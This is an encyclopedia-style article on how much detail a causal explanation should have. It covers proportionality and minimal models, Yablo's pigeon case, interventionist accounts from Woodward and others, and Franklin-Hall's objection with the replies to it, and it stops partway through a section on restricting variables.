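# How much detail an explanation should have: proportionality and minimal models

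## How much detail should an explanation have?

In the philosophy of science, how much detail an explanation should have is a question more about its quality than its truth. Two explanations of an event can both be true and cite real causes, while one is plainly better. The worse one may include irrelevant details, or it may be so general that a reader learns little from it. The question became prominent in the 1960s and 1970s, when philosophers were arguing over whether psychology and biology explain anything that a finished physics would not explain at least as well. It now comes up wherever people can describe a system, such as a machine-learning system, in far more detail than anyone can use.

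The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992, and James Woodward discusses it in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021). A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Her trainer shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. We could explain this by saying that the target was scarlet or that it was red. The target was both, since scarlet is a shade of red, but the second explanation seems better. Someone who hears only the first does not learn that Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target, and may well conclude that she would not have. Yablo went further and held that the scarlet claim is false in this case. Woodward treats the fit between cause and effect as a matter of degree, so on his view the scarlet claim can be true but worse than the red one. The judgement that it is worse comes from philosophers, and Woodward noted in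 2021 that he knew of no study that had put the two claims to ordinary people.

Hilary Putnam had made a similar point in 1975 with a peg and a board. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) gives the measurements. The board has a square hole 1 inch on a side and a circular hole 1 inch in diameter. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on a side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam's explanation is geometrical. The peg and the board are rigid, and the peg's face is slightly smaller than the square hole but measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. *The Explanatory Value of Selecting the Appropriate Scale(s)* (Jansson) observes that one could in principle give a step-by-step account of the molecules instead. Putnam thought that such an account would obscure the relevant facts. The geometrical explanation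 would hold just as well if the peg were made of a continuous material with no molecules.

Sober is not persuaded. The peg's shape and rigidity depend on its molecules, so in his view a person who explains why it went through the square hole by reciting their positions has explained too much, which is different from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg went through because it was green would be a mistake, but we don't need a theory of detail to reject that explanation, since the peg's colour has no causal bearing on where it fits. The dispute is about the harder cases, in which the extra material is causally involved but still seems to make the explanation worse.

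### Variables, interventions and what-if questions

Philosophers call what needs explaining the *explanandum*, and what someone cites to explain it the *explanans*. For Sophie, the explanandum is her pecking and the explanans is the colour of the target. An explanandum also has a contrast, an alternative that did not happen. Here the question is why Sophie pecked rather than not pecking. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, says it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts.

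The contrast affects how much detail is appropriate. Suppose a differently trained bird pecks hard at scarlet targets and gently at targets of any other shade of red. If the question is why this bird pecked hard rather than gently, "because the target was scarlet" is the right answer, and "because it was red" leaves out the relevant detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a similar case from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A full physical account of a breaking window would include many influences on exactly how the glass shattered, but most of them are irrelevant to explaining only the fact that it shattered.

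Much of the recent debate uses the vocabulary of *interventionism*, the view, which Woodward developed at length in 2003, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The X and Y here are *variables*. A variable is anything that can take at least two values, and philosophers use variables to represent causes and effects. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, sets up the pigeon with two of them. *Red* has the value 1 if the target is red and 0 if it is some other colour. *Peck* has the value 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 if she does not. The causal claim is then a small equation:

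*Peck* = *Red*

An *intervention* is an ideal change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. Swapping the red target for a green one, and altering nothing else, is an intervention on *Red*. Blanchard illustrates why this restriction matters. Suppose someone changed the colour of the target and also repainted the Golden Gate Bridge. Sophie would stop pecking, but that would be no evidence that the colour of the bridge had anything to do with it. People need not be able to carry out an intervention, as long as the change is possible in principle and its consequences are definite.

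Woodward's minimal condition for causation is quite weak. X is a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. For Sophie, the background includes her training and her being awake, and the change from red to green is enough. Franklin-Hall (2014) emphasizes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that the condition requires only one effective intervention in one kind of circumstance. She also notes that interventionists put almost no limits on what may count as a variable, so moods and interest rates qualify as readily as the positions of particles.

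An explanation of a particular event adds a statement of what the cause actually was. In Blanchard's version of Woodward's account, a minimally adequate explanation of why Y had the value *y* consists of two things:

1. a true statement that some other variable X had the value *x*;
2. a causal claim, Y = f(X), that correctly describes how Y would respond to interventions on X, and from which it follows that for at least one other value of X, Y would not have been *y*.

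For the pigeon, the first is *Red* = 1 and the second is *Peck* = *Red*. Together they imply that Sophie would peck, as she did, and that she would not have pecked if the target had been another colour.

The second implication is what makes this an explanation, on the interventionist view, and not just a derivation of the result. It answers a *what-if question*, a question about how the explanandum would have differed had the explanans differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration from physics shows how far this can go. The strength of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire is

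E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A physicist derives the formula from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, together with the shape of the wire and the way the charge is spread along it. With the same law she can work out what the field would have been had the wire formed a loop, or had someone flattened it into a sheet. No change to the wire's colour would alter the field, and for that reason colour has no place in the explanation. This is how interventionists separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones.

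However, the test does not distinguish "red" from "scarlet". The variable *Scarlet* has the value 1 if the target is scarlet and 0 if it is cyan. An intervention that changes the target from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie from pecking, so *Scarlet* meets the minimal condition, and the equation *Peck* = *Scarlet* holds for both of its values. Anyone who thinks "because it was red" is the better explanation needs a further standard to say why.

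### What it means to remove detail

Scarlet is a *determinate* of red, and red is its *determinable*. A determinate is more specific than its determinable, so anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing need not be scarlet. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, represents the relation geometrically. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so each shade occupies a region in a three-dimensional space, and the region for a shade of red lies wholly inside the larger region for red. Blanchard defines a matching relation between explanations. One explanation is more abstract than another if the second's explanans entails the first's but not vice versa.

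Disputes over how much detail an explanation should have are mostly about claims that describe the same feature of the world more or less precisely. Suppose one explanation of a car crash says the car took the bend at 50 miles an hour, and another says it took the bend at more than 30. Both describe the car's speed, and the first can't be true unless the second is. Choosing between two separate causes is a different problem. Franklin-Hall describes a crash that would have been prevented by either a dry road or a calm driver. The wet road and the driver's anger are distinct causes because they can vary independently, and neither is a more detailed description of the other.

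Putnam's peg fits the pattern less neatly, because the molecular description adds dimensions of variation that squareness lacks, including what the components are, how they bond and at what angles. Moving from the molecules to the shape therefore drops whole dimensions, whereas moving from scarlet to red only widens the range within the same dimensions. Haug argues that one kind of omission can occur without the other, and that dropping dimensions can remove irrelevant detail from an explanation even when the result applies to no more cases than before.

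In both examples, the simpler explanation is an *abstraction*, in the sense that it leaves out detail without saying anything false. One of Haug's examples is a sphere that spins as it moves along a straight line at constant speed. A physicist who writes down only the equation for its motion along the line leaves out the spin, but what she writes is true.

*Idealization* means deliberately representing something as it is not. Physicists sometimes model a gas as having infinitely many particles in an infinite volume, with a fixed ratio of particles to volume. No real gas is infinite, but the assumption lets them leave the container's walls, and whatever happens near them, out of the calculation. Haug lists this model among his cases of abstraction because it omits the walls, but it omits them by assuming something false about the gas.

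Idealizations are common in science, but unlike abstractions they are known to be false, so it is hard to see how they can explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens answers that the false parts concern only factors that make no difference to what is being explained. They therefore do not harm the explanation, and a reader may even learn from them that those factors make no difference.

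### Too detailed and too general

Even if "red" improves on "scarlet" by being less specific, still less specific answers are not always better. Suppose, as Franklin-Hall does, that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled her or offered her food. Then it is true that she pecked because she saw a red target, or someone tickled her, or someone offered her food. This claim passes the minimal test, since she would not have pecked if all three had been absent. But it is a poor answer, because the person who asked still does not know which of the three it was.

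People prefer explanations that are fairly abstract but not too abstract, and a theory of explanation should make sense of that preference. Blanchard, following Brian Weatherson, calls this the Goldilocks problem. He limits it to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of everything that makes them peck may be a good answer.

Perhaps people simply dislike being told more than they asked for. Their preference for less detail would then reflect how conversation works and have little to do with causes, leaving nothing here for a theory to explain. Thomas Bontly argued roughly this in 2005 about the demand that causes fit their effects. The argument is plausible for the pigeon and peg examples, but less so for disputes over what a science has achieved. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse with which a nerve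 cell signals, gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver concluded that the model was deficient as an explanation, a sketch of a mechanism with parts still to fill in. Other philosophers, including Robert Batterman, Collin Rice, Mazviita Chirimuuta and Lauren Ross, hold that leaving detail out can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. More facts about nerve cells would not by themselves settle this disagreement, which is about which facts an explanation needs.

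Philosophers have proposed two standards for how much detail an explanation should have. Under *proportionality*, a good explanation describes the cause in just enough detail to account for its effect. Under the *minimal-model* approach, a drastically simplified model can explain a pattern of behaviour once someone has shown why the details it omits are irrelevant.

The same problem arises for neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each label the photograph might get. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, which are set during training, then adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. Suppose a network labels a photograph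 "cat" and someone asks why. An engineer can print every weight and activation, and the label follows from the input and the weights by arithmetic. The printout is complete and accurate, but the person who asked still doesn't know whether the label depended on the ears or on the sofa in the picture.

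## What makes a cause proportional to its effect?

Philosophers who accept proportionality agree that "red" fits Sophie's pecking, while "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general. But they define the standard differently, and their definitions lead to different answers in less clear-cut cases. They also disagree about whether a claim that fails the standard is false, true but a poor explanation, or merely an odd thing to say.

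### Comparing a cause with more and less specific ones

Yablo's definition depends on a relation he calls *screening off*. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he says that a possible cause c screens off a rival c* from an effect e if and only if e would still have occurred had c occurred without c*. If Suzy screams while she throws a rock at a window, her throw screens off her scream, because the window would have broken even if she had thrown in silence.

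*Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the competing definitions, states Yablo's standard in two parts:

- c is *enough* for e if c screens off all of its determinates from e;
- c is *required* for e if none of c's determinables screens it off from e.

A proportional cause is both enough and required. For Sophie, the verdict depends on two counterfactuals, which Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, works through:

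1. Had the target been red without being scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked.
2. Had the target been coloured without being red, Sophie would still have pecked.

The first claim is true, so red screens off scarlet, and the target did not have to be scarlet. Red also screens off crimson and every other shade of red, so being red was enough. The second claim is false, because she would not have responded to a green target. Being coloured was therefore not enough, and it does not screen off red.

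Whether red is proportional to Sophie's pecking depends partly on what counts as a determinate of red. One candidate is the conjunction "the target was red and Sophie was not wearing a blindfold". Sophie cannot peck at a target she cannot see, so if the target had been red but the conjunction false, she would have been wearing a blindfold and would not have pecked. If the conjunction is a determinate of red, then, the target's being red is not enough for her to peck. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a companion survey of objections, attributes this problem to Jens Jäger and to Vaassen. The natural reply is that the conjunction adds a separate fact about Sophie and does not describe the target's colour more precisely, so it is not a determinate of red in the way that scarlet is.

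Strevens arrives at "red" by starting with what a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls a veridical causal model, a set of true statements that entails the effect by following the way it came about. For Sophie, the set might include the exact shade of the target, her training, the fact that nothing blocked her view, and the slight gravitational pull of the trainer standing nearby. We then delete statements or make them more general, as long as the set still entails that she pecked. We can delete the trainer's gravity immediately. We can també broaden "the target was scarlet" to "the target was red", but not to "the target was coloured", because the set would then allow a green target and no longer entail pecking. Strevens also limits how dissimilar the processes covered by one description may be, because otherwise we could broaden "red" to "red, or someone tickled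 her".

Deleting a statement is different from supposing it false. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, illustrates this with a cannonball that breaks a jar. Removing the statement about gravity leaves gravity's strength open, rather than supposing that there is no gravity. The remaining statements no longer entail that the jar breaks, since gravity might be strong enough to bring the ball down early. Strevens therefore never has to ask what would have happened without the cause, which is an advantage when a backup cause would have produced the effect anyway.

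### Causes and effects that vary together

Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed a definition in 2009 that makes no direct comparison with more specific or more general causes. On their view, c is proportional to e if two conditions hold across the relevant situations:

- whenever c occurs, e occurs;
- whenever c does not occur, e does not occur.

Red passes both conditions. Scarlet fails the condition on absence, because Sophie pecks at a crimson target, which is not scarlet. Coloured fails the condition on presence, because she ignores a green target, which is coloured. The relevant situations have to include some that did not happen, because on a standard rule for counterfactuals, "if c had occurred, e would have occurred" is automatically true whenever c and e both occurred. Under that rule, even "coloured" would pass the condition on presence.

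The result of this test depends on which situations count as relevant. Suppose the trainer's only other card is green. If the target had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and Sophie would not have pecked. Scarlet therefore passes if we consider only what would really have happened. To get the usual verdict that scarlet is too specific, we must count a crimson target as relevant, even though the trainer would never have shown her one. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* raises the same difficulty with a bolt that would not have snapped at all unless it had snapped suddenly, and concludes that relevance is hard to spell out. Yablo's test is safer here because it has us consider a target that is red but not scarlet, however unlikely such a target was.

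Irrelevant additions to a cause also make trouble for these accounts. Consider the claim that Sophie pecked because the target was red and black holes exist. If black holes exist in every relevant situation, this conjunction is true exactly when the target is red, so it passes List and Menzies's test if red does. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* treats this as a serious problem for definitions of their type. Yablo can exclude the conjunction only if it is a determinate of red, on the grounds that Sophie would have pecked at a red target even in a world without black holes. But this conflicts with the natural reply to the blindfold case, which was that such conjunctions are not determinates.

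### Woodward's two versions

Woodward defines proportionality for variables, so his versions apply to quantities such as weight as well as to properties such as being red. His 2010 condition (P) requires an explanation to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different. It must also give only that information, so no two values of the cause variable should lead to the same effect.

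The survey of definitions separates three virtues in proposals of this kind. An equation is accurate if it is right about the situations it covers. It is exhaustive if it covers all the relevant ones. It is parsimonious if different values of the cause always go with different values of the effect. Four ways of representing the target's colour do differently on these counts:

| Values of the cause variable | Accurate? | Exhaustive? | Parsimonious? |
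|---|---|---|---|
| red / not red | yes | yes | yes |
| scarlet / not scarlet | no, since crimson also leads to pecking | yes | yes |
| scarlet / cyan | yes | no | yes |
| one value for every shade | yes | yes | no |

The scarlet/cyan variable satisfies (P) as Woodward worded it, and Franklin-Hall used this to argue that the condition was inadequate. A different objection, based on the last row, led Woodward to drop the "only such information" clause.

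Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober published that objection in 2012. Suppose a quantity Y depends on a quantity X by some function F, and

F(3) = F(22) = 6

while other values of X give other values of Y. On some occasion X is 3, and so Y is 6. Shapiro and Sober's target was the view that a proportional claim says no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. X's being 3 was not necessary, since 22 would have done as well. Yet it seems absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6, and Woodward agreed with them on The Brains Blog. Real dependencies often have this form. If we ignore air resistance, a ball thrown at 30 degrees lands as far away as one thrown at 60 degrees with the same speed, and nobody would reject the angle as an explanation of the distance on that account.

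Shapiro and Sober argued against proportionality as a condition on truth, but their example also counts against (P). Under the second clause of (P), an explanation is worse merely because two values of the cause lead to the same effect. That cannot be right if the effect does depend on the cause in that way.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, therefore replaced (P) with (P*). This condition applies when we are choosing among explanations of the same explanandum that use different variables and all meet the minimal interventionist condition. Other things being equal, we should prefer the one that more fully shows how the explanandum depends on its causes. The choice is limited to explanations we can actually produce. Even if an answer follows in principle from some theory, someone has to set out the dependence so that other people can read it off.

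Woodward supports (P*) by distinguishing two ways a causal claim can go wrong. *Falsity* is claiming a dependence that does not exist. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" has this fault if we take it to imply that she would peck at a target of any colour. *Omission* is failing to represent a dependence that does exist. "Because it was scarlet" meets the minimal condition but leaves out that she also pecks at crimson. The minimal condition already rules out falsity, so proportionality adds a standard for omission.

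Omission comes in degrees. "Because it was scarlet or crimson" leaves out less than "because it was scarlet" and more than "because it was red". Woodward does not make proportionality a condition on truth, partly because truth, unlike omission, does not come in degrees. He also applies the standard only to omissions that result from a poor choice of variable. Smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, so a causal diagram that shows only the yellow fingers omits a real dependence, but he does not call that a failure of proportionality. He admits that the line is somewhat arbitrary, because both kinds of omission have the same underlying fault.

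(P*) handles Shapiro and Sober's example, since F describes the whole dependence of Y on X and nothing more. But the variable with one value for every shade now does as well as red. Combined with a rule stating which shades make Sophie peck, it gives the same information about when she would peck. Woodward concedes that such an explanation is at worst less economical. His new condition permits the coarse variable but does not require it. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, dropping parsimony appears to undermine any preference for generality. We can represent any cause that is sufficient for the effect, however specific, with a variable and a rule that are accurate and exhaustive.

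Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, thinks the more detailed variable can even be the better one. He imagines a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds and a framed picture that weighs 32. The picture falls. With W for the weight in pounds, and F equal to 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it does not, his explanation is

W = 32

F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise

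F = 1

The first line gives the actual weight, and the second gives the rule for how falling depends on weight. Together they satisfy Woodward's condition perfectly, although 32 pounds is much more specific than "more than 20". The variable W also helps someone work out the cost of shipping the picture, or whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. A variable whose only values are "more than 20 pounds" and "20 pounds or less" is of little use for anything except this hook.

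Hitchcock thinks most discussions of proportionality assume that the phrase naming the cause must by itself convey both what happened and how the effect depends on it. This seems right about Sophie. "Because it was scarlet" is a poor answer because it doesn't include the rule for how her response depends on color, and adding that rule mostly resolves the complaint. Woodward largely accepted the point, but replied that there is still a question about the right level of detail, and that his standard still lets us stop once we have cited enough to determine the effect.

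In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that people simplify their picture of what causes what by throwing away some of the information. A standard that always favours more complete information about dependence implies that they shouldn't. Since Woodward treats people's actual reasoning as evidence about how we ought to reason, Kinney and Lombrozo think this conflict counts somewhat against his view.

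### Truth, explanation or conversation

List, Menzies and Strevens make proportionality a condition on the truth of causal claims. In 1992 Yablo denied that proportionality was necessary for causation and said that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidate causes, but in his paper on superproportionality he writes "c causes e only if" the conditions hold.

The best argument for treating proportionality as a condition on the truth of causal claims comes from the philosophy of mind. Suppose someone in pain winces. A brain state was sufficient for the wince, so the pain, if it is distinct from that brain state, seems to have contributed nothing. Yablo replies that the person would still have winced if a different brain state had underlain the same pain. The pain therefore screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause. On this view, the claim that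 the brain state caused the wince is false, so the brain state does not compete with the pain as a cause.

Ordinary judgements support only part of this. Vaassen describes a man called Dougie who wears a hat every weekday but boots only on Fridays. On a Friday he checks his calendar and puts on both. It seems false that he put on the boots because the calendar showed a weekday, since, as Yablo would say, another weekday would not have been enough. But he did put on the hat because the calendar showed a weekday, and it also seems true that he put it on because the calendar showed Friday, although Friday was not required. Similarly, Socrates died both because he drank poison and because he drank hemlock. Vaassen concludes that causes have to be enough for their effects but do not have to be required in Yablo's sense. This weakens the argument about pain, because the objection to the brain state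 was that it was not required.

Preemption makes trouble for the same half of the definition. *Preemption* occurs when one cause brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. Obviously her throw caused the shattering. But as *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* shows, it fails most of the definitions:

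- On Yablo's definition, the throw was not required. Suzy's touching the rock is a more general event than her throwing it, and if she had touched it without throwing, Billy would have broken the window.
- On List and Menzies's definition, the throw fails because the window also shatters in situations where Suzy does not throw.
- A variable for whether Suzy throws does no better under (P). Either both of its values lead to a broken window, which violates parsimony, or the equation wrongly implies that the window would have survived if she had not thrown.

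If proportionality were necessary for truth, we would have to deny that Suzy's throw broke the window.

Strevens draws a solution from Mackie's theory. Mackie held that a cause is a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions sufficient for the effect. One such set includes Suzy's throw, its speed and direction, the position of the window, the laws of motion and the fact that nothing got in the way. Without the throw, the remaining conditions do not entail that the window shatters. Adding Billy's readiness to the set would make the throw redundant, but the throw would still be a cause, because a cause has to be non-redundant in only one sufficient set and the throw is non-redundant in the set without Billy. According to Strevens, Mackie did not see this and accepted that an event with a backup is not really a cause.

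This does not rescue every ordinary claim. Suppose a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut that half of the sledgehammer would also have flattened. "Some half of the sledgehammer hit the chestnut" is more general than "the sledgehammer hit the chestnut" and still sufficient, so on Strevens's definition the second claim looks too specific to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* point out another complication: when two people throw at a glass, the unsuccessful throw has some slight physical influence on how the glass shatters, so it belongs to the full account from which Strevens starts. His verdict then depends on assuming that the two throws are not causally contiguous, roughly that they do not form one continuous range of similar processes.

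Woodward and Brad Weslake avoid these difficulties by treating proportionality as a measure of explanatory value. They accept a weak condition for causation, which many overly specific causes meet. If a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses, the sudden snapping is a cause even if a gradual snapping would have had the same result, because the bridge would have stood if the bolt had stayed intact. "The bolt snapped" is still the better explanation, since it gives more information about the conditions under which the bridge would have collapsed. The main argument for this view is that it lets us accept both claims about Socrates, or both claims about Dougie's hat, and still say why one might be more informative. It also fits the fact that proportionality comes in degrees. On The Brains Blog, Woodward cites experiments that Lien and Cheng published in 2000, in which considerations like proportionality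 strongly influenced people's causal judgements. The experiments do not show whether people were responding to truth or to explanatory value. If causal claims already assert an explanatory relation, as Strevens thinks, truth and explanatory value are also harder to separate.

Bontly attributes the preference for proportional claims to a rule of conversation, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should provide as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Someone who volunteers that the target was scarlet implies that the shade mattered, because otherwise she had no reason to mention it. Even if her claim is true, she has implied something false. This account is attractive because it uses a rule that we already need to understand conversation and adds nothing to the theory of causation or explanation.

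Cei Maslen, who also favours a conversational account, doubts that Grice's maxim is the right one. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "because it was red" conveys that any red target would have had the same effect, and "because it was scarlet" does not, so it is unclear that the more specific claim is more informative. Her proposal relies on contrasts. "Because it was scarlet" is true, since the target was scarlet rather than green, but it misleadingly suggests that it mattered that the target was scarlet rather than crimson. This explains why we tolerate overly specific claims when the context makes the intended contrast clear, but not what is wrong with claims that are too general. If the bridge would have survived a gradual break, "it collapsed because the bolt snapped" leaves out the important fact that the break was sudden, yet there is nothing wrong with the contrast it naturally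 suggests, that the bolt snapped rather than holding. Maslen accepts this result and denies that we have any general preference against causes that are too general.

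## Does proportionality favour causes that are too general?

Maslen's conclusion is unusual, since most philosophers who accept proportionality want it to count against causes that are too general as well as those that are too specific. Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's version cannot do both. His 2010 wording gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". If we strengthen it so that it favours "red" over "scarlet", it also favours "red, or food, or tickling" over "red".

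### From scarlet and cyan to everything at once

Her argument starts with the scarlet/cyan variable, which passes Woodward's condition (P) just as red/not-red does. We can build a variable like this for any event. Its first value is what actually happened, described in as much detail as we like, and its second is an equally detailed alternative under which the effect would have been different. There must be such an alternative, since otherwise the effect would not depend on the cause. Franklin-Hall gives another example to show that the problem is not specific to colour. A pigeon pecks whenever someone puts at least 20 grams on its back, and the actual weight is 30 grams. A variable with the values 30 grams and 10 grams passes (P), and so does one with the values "20 grams or more" and "less than 20 grams". The condition therefore gives no reason to choose the coarser description.

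An obvious fix is to require the variable to be *exhaustive* as well. Woodward seems to have had this in mind, since he complained that "scarlet" tells us too little about the full range of conditions in which the pigeon will peck. Franklin-Hall takes an exhaustive variable to cover every way the laws of physics allow the effect, or its absence, to come about. Red/not-red is then better than scarlet/cyan, because it also covers crimson, green and purple.

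But food and tickling would also make the pigeon peck, and Franklin-Hall adds electrical stimulation of the cerebellum. We can define a variable that has one value if she sees a red target or any of these other things happens, and another value otherwise. This variable passes (P) and covers more possibilities than red/not-red. By this standard, the best explanation of her pecking is that she saw a red target, or got food, or was tickled, or received an electric shock to the brain, which is the kind of answer the standard was supposed to exclude.

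Almost anything we might want to explain can come about in several ways. A vase can break because of a bat or because of dynamite. Franklin-Hall's most realistic example comes from ecology. The number of foxes in an area rose last season, and there are now few rabbits. An ecologist would cite the increase in foxes. The strengthened standard would require her to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, but no ecologist explains things this way.

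A simpler variable, whether or not anyone showed the pigeon a red target, covers all the possibilities but gives the wrong result for some of them. "No red target" includes the occasions on which she saw no target and someone fed her, and on those occasions she pecks.

### Why stability does not help

Woodward also values *stability*. A causal relationship is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs to hold. For a red target to make the pigeon peck, there must be light, and the nerves from her eye to her visual cortex must be intact. For food to have the same effect, there may have to be enough moving air to carry the smell. The relationship between the four-way cause and pecking needs all these conditions, because any of the four might be the one that occurs. It is therefore less stable than the relationship between red and pecking. Stability thus seems to be the right counterweight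 to exhaustivity, and perhaps the best explanation balances the two.

Franklin-Hall answers by building the background conditions into the cause. The new variable has one value if the pigeon sees a red target in good light with her visual nerves intact, or is offered food in moving air with her sense of smell intact, or is in any other complete set of circumstances in which she would peck. It has its other value in all other circumstances. Changes in the background can no longer upset the relationship, because nothing is left in the background. The variable is as stable as a law of physics, it is exhaustive and it passes (P). There is therefore nothing to trade off, and the winning explanation is even less informative than before. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Franklin-Hall remarks that, by this standard, the doctor's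 explanation is flawed partly because it gives too much information.

She thinks the problem arises because interventionists set no limits on what counts as a variable. Most of those who reply agree and look for a principled way to exclude some variables. They differ mainly in how much they have to assume about the world to do this.

### Separate causes and separate variables

Woodward replies that tickling the pigeon and the colour of the target are separate variables. An experimenter can change either one without changing the other, and they affect pecking by different pathways. A causal diagram should therefore have an arrow to pecking from each variable, not a single arrow from a combined one.

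The separate arrows carry information that the single arrow does not. Blanchard, comparing this reply with his own, explains that blindfolding the pigeon would break the connection between colour and pecking but leave tickling as effective as ever. We can represent this by deleting one of the two separate arrows, but a combined variable has only one arrow, so it can't represent a partial break. Separate variables also support certain inferences from data. If we know that the pigeon pecked and that nobody tickled her, the target is more likely to have been red, even though its colour is in general unrelated to tickling. Since the combined variable omits all this, Woodward concludes that it does worse on his revised condition (P*), which favours the fuller account of what the effect depends on.

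This is a good description of how scientists choose variables. A researcher who wanted to predict pecking would normally treat colour, food and tickling as separate variables in her model. But the reply works only if we can already tell one pathway from two. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* asks for precise criteria for doing so, at least if we want to know which facts about the world make one explanation better than another. For example, a pigeon's brain might process dark and light shades of red quite differently, and it isn't clear whether "red" would then combine two pathways.

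Franklin-Hall had raised a different worry about using a network of separate variables. If we judge the network as a whole for exhaustivity, she argues, there will be an equally exhaustive network in which the actual cause is a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan, so we again have no reason to prefer "red". Woodward can reply that a single target cannot be both scarlet and crimson, so a scarlet/cyan variable and a further variable for the other colours could not vary independently, and by his own rule they should not be separate. His rule helps less with her other worry, that once we allow networks, the most detailed one will always answer the most what-if questions.

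### Which interventions would have changed the outcome?

Blanchard's own reply concerns explanations of single events. He asks why an interventionist should value exhaustivity. On his view, we explain an event by identifying interventions that would have changed it. If we learn that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, we know of one such intervention, making the target cyan. If we learn instead that she pecked because it was red rather than some other colour, we can still infer that cyan would have prevented the pecking, since cyan is not red. We also learn that green would have prevented it and that crimson would not.

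We lose some information when we replace "red" with "red, or food, or tickling" as the cause of the pigeon's pecking. We learn that she would not have pecked if the target had been another colour and nobody had fed or tickled her. But we can no longer tell whether changing the colour alone would have stopped her, since someone may have been tickling her at the time.

One might object that, since nobody was feeding or tickling the pigeon, changing the colour is one way to ensure that none of the three things happens. Blanchard replies that an intervention on the combined variable has to control all three, and changing the colour does not control whether anyone tickles her. This reply depends on the technical definition of an intervention, but his main point does not. Someone who hears only the combined explanation knows less about what changing the colour would have done.

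Blanchard argues that the cases differ because crimson is an *alternative* to scarlet, while tickling is *distinct* from the colour of the target. One target can't be two shades all over, but a pigeon can see red while someone tickles her. He therefore revises exhaustivity so that an explanation improves only by covering more alternatives. "Red" still beats "scarlet", but the standard no longer favours adding tickling to "red".

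It does not favour "red" over the list either, so he adds a second principle, *Specificity*. If a general cause amounts to "A or B or C", and changing A alone would have changed the outcome but changing B or C alone would not, then A is the better explanation. The list suggests that stopping the tickling might have stopped the pecking, although there was no tickling.

The two principles work together in Blanchard's example of a window that breaks when Suzy throws a rock at 3.8 metres per second. Any speed above 3 metres per second would have broken it. "She threw it at more than 3 metres per second" is better than giving the exact speed, because different speeds are alternatives to one another. It is also better than "she threw it at more than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off nearby", because the bomb is distinct from the throw and no bomb was involved. If two causes were present and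 either would have been enough, Blanchard has to consider what changing one would have done had the other been absent. He leaves the question of when we may suppose such an absence to theories of causation.

The main objection to Specificity is that it may rule out too much. Sophie the pigeon could have seen a red tile or a red shirt, and we can change the colour of either without changing the other. "She saw something red" then seems to amount to "the tile was red, or the shirt was red, or ...", and Specificity counts against it. Blanchard answers that "a red target" normally refers to the particular target she saw. That seems right for Sophie, but according to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, his principle still threatens to count many ordinary causes as disjunctive, that is, as different things joined by "or".

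Blanchard discusses one case in which no such reference is available. Four islands are connected by bridges, and we want to know why nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and end up where she started. The general answer is that at least one island has an odd number of bridges. Suppose that the first two do. Specificity implies that this answer is too general, because changing the number of bridges at the third or fourth island would not make the walk possible. Blanchard accepts this, and says that someone who can't tell which islands are odd doesn't fully understand why the walk is impossible. But he concedes that naming the two islands is not enough. Removing one bridge from each might make the other two islands odd, and the walk would still be impossible. The general fact therefore has to stay in the explanation. This seems to me to limit the principle, because sometimes the "or" claim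 is a large part of what we need to understand.

### Restricting what a variable may represent

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, keeps (P) as Woodward wrote it but restricts the variables to which it applies. A variable must always have at least one of its values (exhaustivity) and never more than one (exclusivity). Her exhaustivity condition is weaker than Franklin-Hall's. A variable for the colour of a paint chip has to cover every colour the chip could be, but it doesn't have to cover everything else that might make a pigeon peck.

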